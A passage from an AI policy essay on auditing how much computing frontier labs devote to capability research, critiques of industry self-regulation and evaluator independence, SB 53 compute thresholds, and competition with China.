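To verify the change, each company would log all its computing, including who used it, for how long and on what data. AI systems and people would then sort the work into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean suggest starting with the frameworks that SB 53 requires, then moving to disclosures with stronger penalties for misreporting, such as financial reports.

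Companies would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that they didn't count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to come up. If a fraction q of the computing in this category really went to capability research, the chance that all 30 projects would be honest is about

(1 − q)³⁰.

The sample includes at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time when q is 10%, and 45% of the time when q is 2%. Even at 2%, a company that kept cheating for a year would almost certainly have at least one such project sampled. Someone would still have to recognise it as mislabelled, and sampling can't reveal computing that the company left out of its logs or rented elsewhere.

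Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak against a company determined to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 20% for capability research might be using 26%. That is 30% more than it reported, but still far below the original 66%.

### Who polices the companies

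Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) criticises Amodei's September essay mainly for trusting the AI industry to regulate itself. Karpf adds that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because Amodei would require every company to adopt testing and auditing practices Anthropic already has. The two-lab example gives this some support, since the shared rule slows the careful lab by 5% and its rival by 19%. But any rule that removes the advantage of carelessness will favour companies that are already careful. Karpf's objection to self-regulation is stronger, because companies shouldn't choose which precautions count.

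Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earn a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the company's own funders pay them equally well, they have a different reason not to upset the company. Bank supervisors work inside banks too, but governments require banks to accept them and can impose large fines.

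Amodei's November proposal would partly address this by making inside evaluators a legal requirement, but they would still need funding that the company couldn't withdraw. The White House Accord has no legal force and no regulator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the largest labs. Altman could slow OpenAI without anyone's permission. The usual reply is that its rivals would then overtake it. That explains why OpenAI wants a shared rule, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI's proposal for having no one to enforce the rule.

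### Developers outside the rules

A shared rule protects a careful lab only from competitors that have to follow it, and the rule may miss some of them by accident. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold based on computing power can also be too broad, and the EU's lower one may soon cover hundreds of ordinary models. Thresholds based on capability would avoid both problems, but a developer would have to test a model before knowing which rules applied.

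The most common objection to an American rule is that Chinese developers would catch up. If a four-week blocking test slowed every American lab by 19% while Chinese labs kept their current pace, the average American lead of seven months would disappear in about three years. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends on American advances, because Chinese labs would then slow down too. A rule that only delayed releases by four weeks would reduce the lead in public models by four weeks in total.

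Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. He wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China on safety. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress. The White House had by then taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it wouldn't require Chinese labs to wait for safety tests.
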